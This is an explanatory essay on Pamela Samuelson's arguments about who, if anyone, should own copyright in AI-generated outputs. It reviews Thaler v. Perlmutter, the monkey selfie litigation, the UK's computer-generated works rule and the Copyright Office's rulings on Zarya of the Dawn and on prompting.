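# Pamela Samuelson on human authorship and copyright in AI-generated outputs

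## The human authorship requirement and Thaler v. Perlmutter

Pamela Samuelson, a professor of law and information at the University of California, Berkeley, has written since 1986 on who, if anyone, should own the copyright in what a computer generates. She argues that if the law must assign an owner to an output (the text, image, music or code that a generative AI system produces), it should be the user who ran the system. In the United States, however, there may be no copyright to own, because the law protects only what a human being has authored. Lawyers call this the human authorship requirement. The leading case on it, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture whose owner named a machine as its sole author.

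Samuelson has taught in both Berkeley's law school and its School of Information since 1996, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile, *Pamela Samuelson*, and she co-founded Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes public access to knowledge. She also writes a legal column for computer scientists in Communications of the ACM. In her July 2020 column, she described AI authorship in the 1980s as a "toy problem" because no program had yet generated anything of commercial significance. *The Next Rembrandt*, a convincing portrait that a team of art experts and computer scientists generated from digitised Rembrandts, persuaded her that this was no longer true. Five years later, her column *AI Authorship Revisited* dated the change to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The columns give different dates, but in both she holds that the puzzle was always intellectually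 interesting and began to matter once outputs had commercial value.

### Authors, owners and registration

Copyright in the United States begins when an author fixes an original work in a tangible form, such as paper or a computer file. Originality requires only that the author created the work independently and that it shows at least a little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), as Samuelson summarises it, the Supreme Court made originality a constitutional requirement and held that the white pages listings in a telephone directory did not meet it.

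The author of a work does not always own its copyright. The author is normally the first owner, but can sign the copyright over to someone who wrote nothing. In nineteenth-century America, married women wrote books eligible for copyright while the law forbade them to own it. When a work is "made for hire", the law considers the employer to be the author of what an employee makes, which is how companies can be authors. Samuelson distinguishes the author-in-fact, whatever actually produced a work, from the author-in-law, whoever the law treats as its author. In 2020 she wrote that AI software may be the author-in-fact of an output, and the hard question is whether it can also be an author-in-law.

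Registering a work with the US Copyright Office (the Office) only confirms a copyright that has existed since the work's creation, as Judge Beryl Howell (2023) explained in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The author of a US work normally needs to register it before suing a copier. If the Office correctly refuses a work because it has no human author, the work never had a copyright. An applicant whose work is refused can ask the Office to reconsider twice, the second time before its Review Board, and can then challenge the refusal in court. The court looks only at the record the Office had, and that rule settled a good part of Thaler's case.

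### The computer as a camera

The law's model for machines in creative work is the camera. Although a camera records a scene mechanically, the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) because the photographer had conceived the picture and then posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

By the mid-1960s the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, was telling Congress that computers raised a similar problem. The Register thought the crucial question was whether a human had authored the work with a computer's help or a machine had conceived and executed it. The Office put a human authorship rule in its practice manual in 1973. A year later Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, or CONTU, to study photocopying and computers.

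In its *Final Report*, which Samuelson dates to 1979 and the courts to 1978, CONTU found no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes authorship to a work. The commissioners called the computer "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, which does only what someone directs it to do. In their view, a work is eligible for copyright only if a person contributed at least minimal creative effort when it was produced, whatever device the person used. They thought the author was obviously the person who employs the computer. Whoever wrote the program has no claim to the result merely by having written it, just as a novelist does not become the author of someone else's translation. CONTU concluded that Congress did not need to act.

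That conclusion depended on what computers could do in the 1970s. The commissioners observed that machines able to create works independently did not yet exist, and they cited a letter from John McCarthy, director of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, suggesting that the prospect was too speculative to consider. A system whose user cannot foresee the picture it will produce fits poorly with their description of the computer as an inert instrument. CONTU's report is therefore better evidence of what Congress took "author" to mean in the 1970s than of who counts as the author of an output now.

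### The monkey selfie

Courts considered whether an animal could be an author before they considered the same question for a machine. In 2011 Naruto, a crested macaque in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, allegedly took several photographs of himself with a camera belonging to the British photographer David Slater. Slater claimed copyright because he had set up the camera and chosen its settings. In 2015 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued him on the monkey's behalf, arguing that Naruto was the author and owner.

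In *Naruto v. David John Slater et al*, the trial judge, William Orrick (2016), held that Naruto was not an "author" within the meaning of the Copyright Act and could not sue under it. He made no finding on Slater's own claim and did not declare the photographs free for all to use. Samuelson went further than the ruling in her 2020 column, writing that the judge found no human author and that the photographs were therefore in the public domain. She also wrote that the Copyright Office had refused to register a claim in the selfie. Orrick mentioned no such application. He relied on the December 2014 edition of the Office's manual, which lists a "photograph taken by a monkey" among the things the Office will not register.

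The Ninth Circuit's 2018 decision in *Naruto v. Slater* was narrower still. Judge Carlos Bea held that animals lack "statutory standing", the right to sue under a particular law, because Congress had not plainly given it to them in the Copyright Act. He added that the Act's references to an author's children, widow or widower imply that authors are human. PETA and Slater had already settled, with Slater agreeing to pay a quarter of his earnings from the book of photographs to charities protecting the macaques' habitat.

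In 2025, Samuelson wrote more briefly that a court ruled the animal could not own copyright in its photographs, which is closer to what happened. Her earlier conclusion may well be right, since a work with no author has no owner, but it also requires deciding that Slater was not the author, which neither court did. The case is therefore good authority against non-human claimants, but much less useful against a human who sets up the conditions for a picture and lets something else make it, which is closer to an AI user's position.

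### The application and the refusal

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. He wanted to register copyright in a picture it generated, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, to establish a principle. Samuelson thinks he could easily have obtained a certificate by not mentioning the machine.

On the application form, Thaler listed "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the claimant, basing his claim to the copyright on "Ownership of the machine". He described the work as "Created autonomously by machine" and, in a note to the Copyright Office, asked it to treat the picture as a work made for hire belonging to the machine's owner. Sources disagree on when he filed. The Review Board's letter, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy in *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, gives the date as November 3, 2018, while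 the appeals court gives May 19, 2019. The Office refused him in August 2019, again in March 2020, and finally through the Review Board in February 2022.

Samuelson wrote in her 2025 column that Thaler's application mentioned he had authored the image by entering a prompt. Both court opinions contradict her, quoting the form and Thaler's two requests for reconsideration, in which he agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship". He claimed later, in his court papers, that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". Howell held that such statements directly contradicted the record and came too late. The law firm Mayer Brown made a similar mistake in one version of a client alert, *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case*, which described Thaler as having "provided prompts". Those words are absent from the same sentence in *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship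 Case* (2026), which the firm updated after talking to him.

Thaler said in his application that no human had contributed anything, so the Copyright Office and the courts did not have to decide how much a user must contribute. An application based on prompting would have forced them to decide that.

Howell ruled against Thaler on August 18, 2023, writing that "human authorship is a bedrock requirement of copyright." She cited *Sarony* and the 1909 Copyright Act, under which a "person" could secure copyright. She also cited cases about books that their claimants attributed to spirits or celestial beings, in which courts had looked for human creativity in the selection, arrangement and editing. Thaler argued that the copyright had passed to him through property law or as a work made for hire, but Howell reasoned that none could pass to him if none had ever arisen.

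### The D.C. Circuit's reading of the Act

The D.C. Circuit affirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on March 18, 2025. Because Congress had not defined "author," Judge Patricia Millett looked at how it had used the word elsewhere in the Copyright Act.

Millett argued that the Copyright Act's provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. Copyright vests in the author immediately, so an author must be able to hold property. It generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, the right to terminate certain transfers passes to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren. Transfers of ownership need a signature. Unpublished works qualify whatever their author's nationality or domicile, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one whole. Machines have no families, nationalities or intentions. Where Congress wrote about machines and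 computer programs, it treated them as things that people own, maintain and repair. Millett added that no single one of these human attributes is a condition of authorship, since a childless author is still an author.

Millett also inferred from history that Congress had kept the settled meaning of "author" when it passed the Act in 1976, because the Office had already adopted its human authorship rule. CONTU's final report came out too late to show this by itself, so she cited summaries of its earlier meetings, at which no member had suggested that a computer was anything other than a tool.

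Thaler's best argument is that Congress never wrote that an author must be human, and that the Copyright Act already recognizes nonhuman authors. His lawyers, Abbott and Lamoureux (2024), pointed out in *Appellant's Reply Brief* that companies and governments have counted as authors for over a century. Congress gave works made for hire a fixed term not tied to anyone's life, and exempted them from the termination rights that pass to an author's family. On this reading, the Act's provisions about death and widows apply to some authors without excluding others. The lawyers saw no reason to refuse protection to an AI system's work when the law can protect the work of a legal fiction.

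Millett answered by pointing to the work-made-for-hire provision, which says an employer is "considered the author". She reasoned that if Congress had thought a company could really be an author, it would have written that the employer *is* the author. Under the provision as written, a human creates the work and the law transfers authorship to the employer at the same moment. She also noted that works made for hire must still be "original works of authorship", so the human requirement still applies. Her argument relies heavily on one verb, and her suggestion that the fixed terms of 95 or 120 years approximate a human lifespan is weaker. But Thaler's corporate examples do not really help him, because on Millett's reading each involves a human creator, and he had told the Office that his picture had none.

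Samuelson reports a different answer to the same argument from the Office's January 2025 report on whether outputs qualify for copyright. The Office replied that courts have looked for an author's intellectual contribution for well over a hundred years, and that *Feist* made originality a constitutional requirement. In the Office's view, generative AI outputs do not meet that requirement given the present state of the technology. Samuelson does not say whether this reasoning satisfies her. It has a gap, because the listings in *Feist* lacked any creativity and the Court did not have to decide whether creativity must come from a person. The Office has to rely on the older photography cases for that point. Its reasoning would also limit Congress more than Millett's does, since Congress could change her result by amending the Act but could not remove a constitutional requirement by statute.

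### What the courts left open

Millett expressly declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. She also did not decide whether making and using the machine made Thaler himself the author. The district court had held that he gave up that argument before the Copyright Office, and his opening brief on appeal challenged that finding in a single sentence. The appeals court thought this too little to preserve the argument and treated the argument as waived. In their reply brief, his lawyers insisted that he had always called himself the work's human originator, if not its author in the traditional sense of putting pen to paper.

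The court denied rehearing in May 2025, and Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on October 9. The academics Yanisky-Ravid, Lawrence Lessig and colleagues (2025) supported him in a *Brief of Amici Curiae*. The government initially waived its right to respond, but the justices requested a response, according to a Department of Justice (2025) letter. The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), framed the case around an image with no human author. In *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, the law professor Dennis Crouch (2026) saw this as a strategic narrowing that kept the harder questions about human and AI collaboration out of the dispute.

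On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The denial was not a ruling on the merits, so it neither approved Millett's reasoning nor set a national rule. Her decision stands and binds courts within the D.C. Circuit, but other appeals courts need not follow it. The Seventh Circuit had already held, in a 2011 case about a cultivated garden, that authors must be human.

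The decision does not prevent a person from claiming copyright in a work made with AI. Millett wrote that the author need only be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". That wording covers both the programmer and the user, and she did not need to choose between them. She also mentioned disagreements over applications that do name a human author, such as the one for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose AI-generated images the Office had refused to register. She said that how much a person must contribute to such a work was "neither here nor there" in a case where the only listed author was a machine.

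## Samuelson's answer: if anyone owns an output, it should be the user

Thaler wanted the law to treat a machine as an author. Samuelson had rejected that idea in 1986, in *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works*, published in the University of Pittsburgh Law Review. She considered whether the copyright in a computer's output should go to the machine, the programmer, the user, several of them jointly or no one, and she chose the user. She thought "a hot contest" was likely because the stakes were high and the statute was ambiguous. Two later scholars describe and quote her arguments. Samantha Fink Hedrick considered the same candidates in a law review article, and Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt University built on one of Samuelson's remarks in a 2024 essay for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

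### The candidates in 1986

Samuelson objected to giving the machine a copyright because the law grants rights to encourage people to create, and machines, she wrote, "do not need to be given incentives to generate output". Hedrick adds that a machine's copyright would normally end up with the machine's owner, so granting one is a roundabout way of choosing a human owner. Thaler's application sought a similar result, with the copyright going to him as the machine's owner.

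The programmer has a better claim, since Samuelson accepted that whoever wrote the program is always a "substantial contributor to the production of any output". But in her view the programmer only makes an output possible, and someone else produces it. The programmer also cannot predict the output any better than anyone else, so Samuelson thought that rights in it would "over-reward" the programmer. Finally, the programmer already has a copyright in the program. Samuelson suggested that programmers should have to choose between selling the program and selling what it generates. Otherwise a company could sell music software and then claim every song its customers made with it.

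Hedrick thinks this undervalues the programmer, who chooses the model, sets its goal, selects the training data and keeps adjusting them until the outputs are satisfactory. She compares unpredictable software to a camera's "sunset" mode, since a novice who doesn't know how the setting works still owns the photograph. She also thinks the choice between selling programs and selling outputs explains why the buyer should own the outputs when a programmer sells the software, but not why a programmer who keeps it should lose the copyright. That criticism is fair, but it does little to weaken Samuelson's conclusion, because a programmer who runs the program to obtain outputs is also its user.

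To support the user's claim, Samuelson compared the user to someone who records a jazz improvisation and so puts the music into the fixed form that copyright requires. Hedrick points out that courts do not treat whoever fixes a work as its author, since a poet who dictates to a stenographer is still the author of the poem. The user's effort does not support the claim either, because the programmer has usually worked harder, and in *Feist*, five years after Samuelson's article, the Supreme Court ruled out labor as a basis for copyright.

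Samuelson also rejected joint ownership. Courts look for an intent to be joint authors, as Hedrick notes, and a software company can hardly intend to co-write a story it never learns about.

The case for no owner is harder to dismiss, because it follows from Samuelson's own objection to the machine as owner. She described copyright as exclusive rights that society awards to authors for a limited time to motivate them to be creative. If a work has no human author, she asked, "how can any human be motivated to create it?" If nobody needed motivating, the public gains nothing by granting the rights. In 2020 she suggested a way around this problem, which was for copyright to encourage something other than creation.

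### The user as the pragmatic answer

In her July 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Samuelson called the user the "pragmatic answer" to the AI authorship puzzle. The user possesses the output, has discovered that it might be worth money, and is generally in the best position to judge its value and profit from it. The user will often have edited, rearranged or adapted the output to make it fit for sale, and will also have paid the software's owner for the right to generate outputs with it.

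Most of these reasons support giving the user a right but do not show that the user is an author. Someone who buys a painting possesses it, has paid for it and may understand its market value better than the painter does, but the painter keeps the copyright unless he signs it away. The user's payment is a better argument against the programmer's claim, since the programmer has already earned something from the software. Even that argument is weaker than it was in 2020, because many people now generate outputs with free chatbots.

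Editing is different because it can itself be authorship. A user who rewrites a generated story may own a copyright in the revisions even without a special rule about outputs. That copyright would not stop a competitor from copying the passages the user left unchanged, so a rule giving the user the whole output would still add protection.

Samuelson distinguishes the author-in-fact from the author-in-law, so she can choose the user without claiming that the user created everything. Some commentators she surveyed in her 2020 column would adapt the work-made-for-hire rule so that a person could be the author-in-law of an output without being its author-in-fact. After *Thaler*, however, a court bound by the D.C. Circuit could not designate the user as author-in-law of an output with no human author unless Congress changed the statute.

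Her answer is also conditional. She wrote that the user should be the owner "if anyone needs to be designated as owner", and that if anyone needs copyright incentives to adapt raw outputs for the public, it is the user. She put the user first among the possible owners, but did not write that anyone needs to be the owner or that every output deserves a copyright. She listed several views held by commentators, including that AI-generated works are in the public domain, where anyone may copy them, and left the definitive answer to legislators and courts.

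### Books from spirits and drawings from software

In her 2020 column, Samuelson found the closest precedents in cases about books whose writers attributed them to supernatural beings. In *Cummins v. Bond* (1927), a British court considered a text that Cummins claimed to have received from the spirit world in a trance. Bond had copied parts of it and argued that if a spirit was the author, no human could own the copyright. The court decided that Cummins was the author because she had "translated" the spirit's message into English.

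*Penguin Books v. New Christian Church* (2000) concerned *A Course in Miracles*, which the Copyright Office at first refused to register because the application named Jesus as the author. A second application, which listed the author as "Anonymous", succeeded. The church later copied the book, believing it was in the public domain, and Penguin, which had acquired the copyright, sued. The court held that the editors' selection and arrangement of the material was creative enough to support a copyright.

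In both cases a human had worked on a text that supposedly came from elsewhere, and the court credited that person. These cases support the claim of a user who edits an output much more than that of one who publishes the first result unchanged. The analogy has another limit, which Samuelson does not discuss. A court that does not accept spirits as authors has only one possible writer to consider in a case like *Cummins*, but an AI system does produce the text, so a court would have to separate its contribution from the user's.

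Samuelson then turned to two cases about software outputs and derivative works, which are new works based on existing ones, such as translations or film adaptations. The owner of the original has the right to control its derivative works, so if an output were a derivative work of the program that generated it, the programmer could control what every user made.

In *Design Data v. Unigate Enterprises* (2017), Unigate had hired a Chinese company that used Design Data's software to generate drawings and models of structural steel for buildings. Design Data claimed that the contractor's copy of the program was infringing and that the drawings were therefore infringing derivative works. The appeals court disagreed. As Samuelson explains the ruling, an output is a derivative work of a program only if it takes some of the program's expression.

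*Rearden v. Walt Disney Co.* (2018) concerned MOVA, a program that turns filmed performances into wire-frame models that animators can build on. Rearden, which owned the copyright in MOVA, claimed that films such as *Beauty and the Beast* were derivative works of the program. The court rejected that claim because the "lion's share" of the creative expression in the films came from Disney. But it let Rearden argue that Disney was liable for its contractor's use of an infringing copy.

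These rulings weaken the programmer's claim but don't establish the user's. Neither court had to decide who owns an output that contains almost no human expression, and Disney's films contained a great deal of it. The reasoning in *Rearden* could help a programmer in a different case, since a modern AI system may supply the lion's share of the expression in a picture that its user requested in a few words.

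### Who made *The Next Rembrandt*?

*The Next Rembrandt* shows why Samuelson thinks ownership is difficult to determine even when everyone agrees on how a work was made. Its makers digitised Rembrandt's paintings, built models of particular features, and used the models to generate a new picture of a man in a hat looking to the right.

Samuelson complained in the 2020 column that some commentators imagine AI software as a black box that takes in data and produces a result. She listed its parts: the training data, the weights given to different criteria, the models that generate all or part of the output, the algorithms that analyze the data, and the software that carries out instructions. Different companies may own these parts, and programmers need considerable know-how to tune them until they produce what the team wants. A rule that gave ownership to every substantial contributor could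 leave a single portrait with many owners.

Rembrandt's paintings are long out of copyright, so no painter could demand a share of this portrait in return for the training data. If a model were trained on the work of living artists, they might also be candidates for ownership. Hedrick considered owners of training data as a separate candidate but found no published article arguing for their ownership. Since then, some respondents to a British government consultation have supported giving creators a share of the rights or income from outputs of models trained on their work, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

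Choosing the user reduces the list of possible owners to one. A publisher who wanted to buy the rights could deal with the person who generated the output, without tracing whoever supplied each component. *The Next Rembrandt* doesn't test this rule well, because the team that built the models also used them to generate the portrait. Its members could claim the picture as programmers or as users, and would then have to settle ownership among themselves. The rule matters more when someone types a request into a commercial system that other people built.

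Samuelson's answer is least convincing when the user does almost nothing. Hedrick cites *Midway v. Artic International*, in which an appeals court held that people who play a video game are not authors of the images on the screen, because the game's design determines the sequence. She thinks a programmer might also have the stronger claim to a song that a machine produces when someone presses a button. She therefore considers blanket rules favoring either programmers or users misleading, and expects licenses to settle most disputes in advance. In practice, those licenses may often favor the user. OpenAI, for example, told the UK Government that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs".

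### Outputs without an author

Scholars who disagree with Samuelson object less to her choice of the user than to the law choosing an owner in advance. In his 2016 article *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, which he summarizes in *AI and Authorship*, the law professor James Grimmelmann argued that naming the computer as author is a bad answer to hard questions that depend on the particular case. Samuelson had also rejected the computer as author thirty years earlier, and Grimmelmann writes that her early work "holds up well". But if the questions depend on the case, a general preference for the user can only be a starting point, because one user may have designed every detail of a picture while another may have just asked for "a cat".

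Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo are more willing to conclude that an output has no author. In *Authors and Machines* (2019), they distinguish fully generative machines, whose makers might claim all the outputs, from partially generative ones, for which they ask who executes the work. They also allow for a third result, the "authorless" output, which is a difficulty for anyone who assumes that the author must be either the programmer or the user. Samuelson's "if anyone" is compatible with this result because it leaves room for an output that belongs to nobody, but it also leaves much of the dispute undecided.

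Gervais comes closest to using Samuelson's 1986 argument against ownership. In response to her remark that the programmer cannot anticipate the output, he called rights in machine-made material "second-degree" intellectual property, because a machine stands between the person and the work. He borrows a test from accident law, which separates the many causes without which an event would not have happened from the "proximate" cause, to which the law assigns responsibility. An electricity company is a cause of an AI-generated picture in the weaker sense, but nobody thinks it should own the copyright. Gervais holds that a human must be the proximate cause of whatever makes the work original.

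He warns against assuming that someone must be rewarded. Scientific discoveries are valuable too, but nobody can own the equation E=mc². Protecting what a machine makes without human creativity would, in his phrase, reward the "sweat of the chip". He accepts that a user who refines a result through successive prompts might sometimes qualify, but expects such cases to be rare. His argument is a serious objection to the reasons Samuelson gave in 2020, though not to her point about editing, because possession, payment and knowledge of the market do not make anyone the cause of a work's originality.

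### Incentives to create and to publish

The best argument against leaving outputs unowned is that people might make fewer of them, or make them less well. Hedrick worries that without copyright, companies and engineers would have less reason to develop creative AI or to use it. Samuelson's argument in the 2020 column is narrower and more plausible, and it implies that copyright encourages publication more than creation. People may need no encouragement to generate outputs, but somebody has to choose the good ones, correct them and bring them to the public, and may not bother if a competitor can immediately copy the result.

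In its January 2025 report, the Copyright Office was not persuaded that outputs need additional protection. It thought developers already had enough incentives under existing law, and it worried about the effect of AI-generated material on human authors. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, also feared competition from outputs. Samuelson's 2025 column mostly reports the Office's reasoning, without endorsing it.

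The Office's point about developers does not fully address Samuelson's concern, which was about the person who prepares an output for sale. But it is also uncertain whether that person needs copyright. If the editing is creative, it can qualify for its own protection. Picking one picture from a hundred and correcting the color may take so little effort that the user would do it without copyright.

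The fear of competition is a stronger reason for caution, but refusing copyright would not end the competition. Some British respondents told the UK Government that removing protection would spare human creators from competing with AI outputs, which overstates the effect. A company that wants cheap background music can use an unowned track as easily as an owned one, and will not have to pay for it. The company could not stop others from using the same track, but that matters most to businesses that sell the music itself. Gervais expects quality, price and speed to push human creators out of the market, and AI would have those advantages whether or not anyone owned its outputs.

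### The British rule

The United Kingdom adopted something close to Samuelson's answer two years after her first article. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protection lasts for 50 years after the work is made. That person is an author-in-law only, because the rule applies only where no human is the author-in-fact. New Zealand, India, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules.

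The Act does not say whether the programmer or the user makes the necessary arrangements, which Hedrick considers wise. The UK Government reads the Act as usually favoring the person who enters the prompt into a general-purpose AI system. On that reading, British law gives the user a copyright whether or not anyone needs one, while Samuelson would give the user a copyright only if someone does.

The rule has a flaw that American lawyers would recognize, which is that it applies only to original works. British courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, with a "personal touch", and it is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that test. The government doubts a court would find that section 9(3) can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but no court has explained what an original work made entirely by a machine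 would be.

Lord Young, the minister who introduced the law, said it would let people invest in artificial intelligence "with confidence". In its March 2026 report, the UK Government found little evidence that anyone uses the law's protection or that it has much economic effect. Computer-generated works were difficult and expensive to produce in the 1980s, but now cost very little. The United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without such a rule. The countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison proves little by itself, but few AI companies asked the government to keep the rule.

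Most respondents to the consultation, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, wanted the protection removed. Of those who answered the question in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping it as it stood. Many of the responses came from the creative industries, so the figure is a poor guide to public opinion. Fewer people answered a question about how removal would affect their own organization, and 41% of them expected at least minor harm, often because they thought removal would cause confusion.

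In March 2026, the government proposed removing the protection unless evidence of its value emerged, and monitoring its use in the meantime. Works that a person creates with AI as a tool would keep their ordinary copyright. AI-generated recordings and films could also keep the separate protection British law gives producers, which does not depend on human creativity, so the change would mainly affect text and images. The proposal did not itself repeal section 9(3).

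## How much human contribution is enough

Even if Britain repeals section 9(3), people there will still own what they create with AI as a tool, so someone will have to decide how much of the creative work a person must do for AI to count as a tool. The US Copyright Office has been deciding this application by application since 2022. An early case was *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose author wrote the story and generated the pictures with Midjourney, an AI system that produces images from text descriptions.

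### *Zarya of the Dawn*, part by part

Kris Kashtanova registered the 18-page book on September 15, 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram and said they had been "open" with the Office about how they made the book, as Morrison Foerster recounts in *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*. The Office disagreed, and in October it told Kashtanova that it would cancel the registration unless they could show that a human had authored the work. Their lawyer replied that Midjourney was merely a tool and that Kashtanova had at least selected and arranged the book's contents, according to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*.

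In a letter of February 21, 2023, the Office rejected the first answer and accepted the second. It found that Kashtanova was the author of the text, as Nixon Peabody reported in *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023). It also found that Kashtanova was the author of the selection and arrangement, because they had combined the pictures with the words in the panels on each page. Copyright can protect the selection and arrangement of a collection even when nobody holds copyright in the individual items.

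The Office refused to protect the pictures themselves. Kashtanova had described making hundreds and sometimes thousands of attempts at an image, changing the prompt (the text that tells the system what to generate) as they went. The Office counted this against them, reasoning that users need so many attempts because "it is not possible to predict what Midjourney will create ahead of time", and therefore do not control the process. It compared prompts to a client's directions to a hired artist, which do not make the client an author.

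Kashtanova had also altered some pictures in Photoshop. The Office judged the changes to one of them too slight to protect. It reached no conclusion on another because it had not seen the unedited version, so anyone who hopes to claim copyright in their edits has reason to keep that version.

The new certificate covers the text and the selection, coordination and arrangement of text and artwork, as Knowing Machines records in *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"* (2025). It kept the original effective date, according to The Fashion Law. Reprinting whole pages without permission would infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but putting a single unedited picture of Zarya on a T-shirt probably would not.

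### From prediction to control

The Office's emphasis on prediction was a mistake. Morrison Foerster pointed out that people can control things they cannot predict. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly what shapes his paint would make, but nobody doubts that he authored his paintings. Samuelson mentioned in her July 2020 Communications of the ACM column that the Office once refused to register a machine-generated splatter of color that somewhat resembled a Pollock. It is hard to explain why Pollock's splatter qualifies and the machine's does not if the test is whether anyone could foresee the result.

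In another column, *U.S. Copyright Office's Questions about Generative AI* (March 2024), Samuelson reviewed public comments on AI submitted to the Office. She mentioned the comments on copyright in outputs only briefly, noting that not everyone agreed with the Office's policy. She wrote that the Office "may have to rethink or refine" its analysis but did not say what it should change.

The Copyright Office refined its position in its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*. It noted that the vast majority of commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI is not eligible for copyright, but that they disagreed about outputs to which a human had contributed something. According to the Office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), an output is eligible only if a human author has "determined sufficient expressive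 elements" in it.

The Office also addressed Pollock, saying that authorship depends on "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome", as quoted in the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. An element of chance does not prevent authorship if a human is still principally responsible for carrying out the idea. This is a better test than the one in the *Zarya* letter because it explains the difference between the painter and the machine. But control comes in degrees, and the Office decides case by case without saying how much is enough.

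### Prompts alone

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. The U.S. Copyright Office relied on disputes between people to show the boundary between idea and expression. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a nonprofit had conceived a sculpture and given the sculptor detailed suggestions, which the appeals court considered unprotected ideas. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man asked a printer to rescale and reletter a collection of maps. The court held that he was the author because he had directed the job in specific detail and the printer only had to transcribe what he wanted.

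The Office thinks an AI system is more like the sculptor than the printer, because outputs may include things the user did not ask for and omit things the user did. Some systems rewrite the prompt before using it, as ChatGPT does when it passes a request to the image model DALL·E 3. The same prompt can also produce different outputs at different times. In her July 2025 Communications of the ACM column, Samuelson presents this reasoning as the Office's and does not say whether she agrees. She also reports that the Office thinks a sufficiently detailed prompt may have its own copyright as a piece of writing, without giving its writer any rights in the picture.

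The economist Joshua Gans, in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, objects that users can sometimes get the same result again. The Office itself noted that Midjourney users can set a "seed", the number that starts the process, and receive nearly identical images from the same prompt. But repeatability is weak evidence of authorship, because a user who gets the same image of a castle twice may have chosen only that it should show a castle.

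A better objection is that some prompts are far more detailed than others. If a user specified the position, shape and color of everything in a picture and the system followed every instruction, the system's role would be much closer to the printer's. The Office left this possibility open. It based its conclusion about prompts on "current generally available technology" and promised to watch for developments that might change it. The conclusion is therefore partly a finding about the systems of January 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

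### Repeated prompting

Users who dislike a result can revise the prompt and try again, which the Office calls "re-rolling" the dice in a passage quoted by the National Law Review. This gives them more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office also thinks that claiming copyright on the basis of repeated prompting resembles claiming it for labor alone, which *Feist* ruled out.

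The National Law Review replies that many artists work by trial and error and make small accidents part of a picture. That is true, but a painter can keep an accidental mark they like and decide what to put beside it, while a user who enters a new prompt may lose everything that was good about the previous picture. The dice comparison therefore works well for a system that starts afresh each time, but badly if the user can build on an existing picture.

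### Authorship by adoption

Some commentators argued that the user's choice is itself creative. Under their theory, authorship by adoption, a person becomes an author by choosing an unplanned result as their own. They could cite *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 decision which held that mezzotints, a kind of engraved print, made from famous paintings were original enough for copyright. The court added that if an engraver's bad eyesight, or shock at a clap of thunder, accidentally produced a variation, "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it".

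The Office acknowledged that the case arguably supports the theory, but rejected adoption alone as a basis for authorship. In her 2025 *Communications of the ACM* column, Samuelson gives two reasons against the theory, which seem to be her own because she doesn't attribute them to the Office. She writes that the thunderclap passage is inconsistent with *Feist*, which requires human creativity, and that a person who discovers a beautiful rock cannot claim copyright in its shape.

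The rock is the more convincing of the two. The justices in *Feist* did not have to consider accidents in creative work. If an unintended effect could never be original, some of Pollock's work would be in doubt too. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over another Midjourney picture, later offered a narrower answer. It calls the thunderclap passage "dictum", a remark that was not needed to decide the case, and reads it as letting an engraver adopt a slip of his own hand but not something that someone else has made. This reading defeats the theory without requiring artists to intend every effect.

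Supporters of adoption can still fairly complain of inconsistency. Kashtanova's choice of pictures counted as creative when they arranged several in a book, but choosing one picture from hundreds does not count. The legal response is that copyright in a selection covers only the combination. It would not give Kashtanova rights in the individual pictures, just as it does not give an anthology's editor rights in the individual poems.

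### Drawings and later changes

Kashtanova later applied to register a different Midjourney image, *Rose Enigma*, and this time they had supplied a drawing. The black-and-white drawing showed part of a woman's face, with roses coming out of her head. Midjourney reproduced it and added realistic facial features and red roses. The Office accepted that the drawing was Kashtanova's and that their copyright extended to whatever remained visible of it in the output, but excluded the features and colors that Midjourney had added. This is consistent with an older refusal, which Samuelson mentioned in 2020, to register a black-and-white film that software had colorized.

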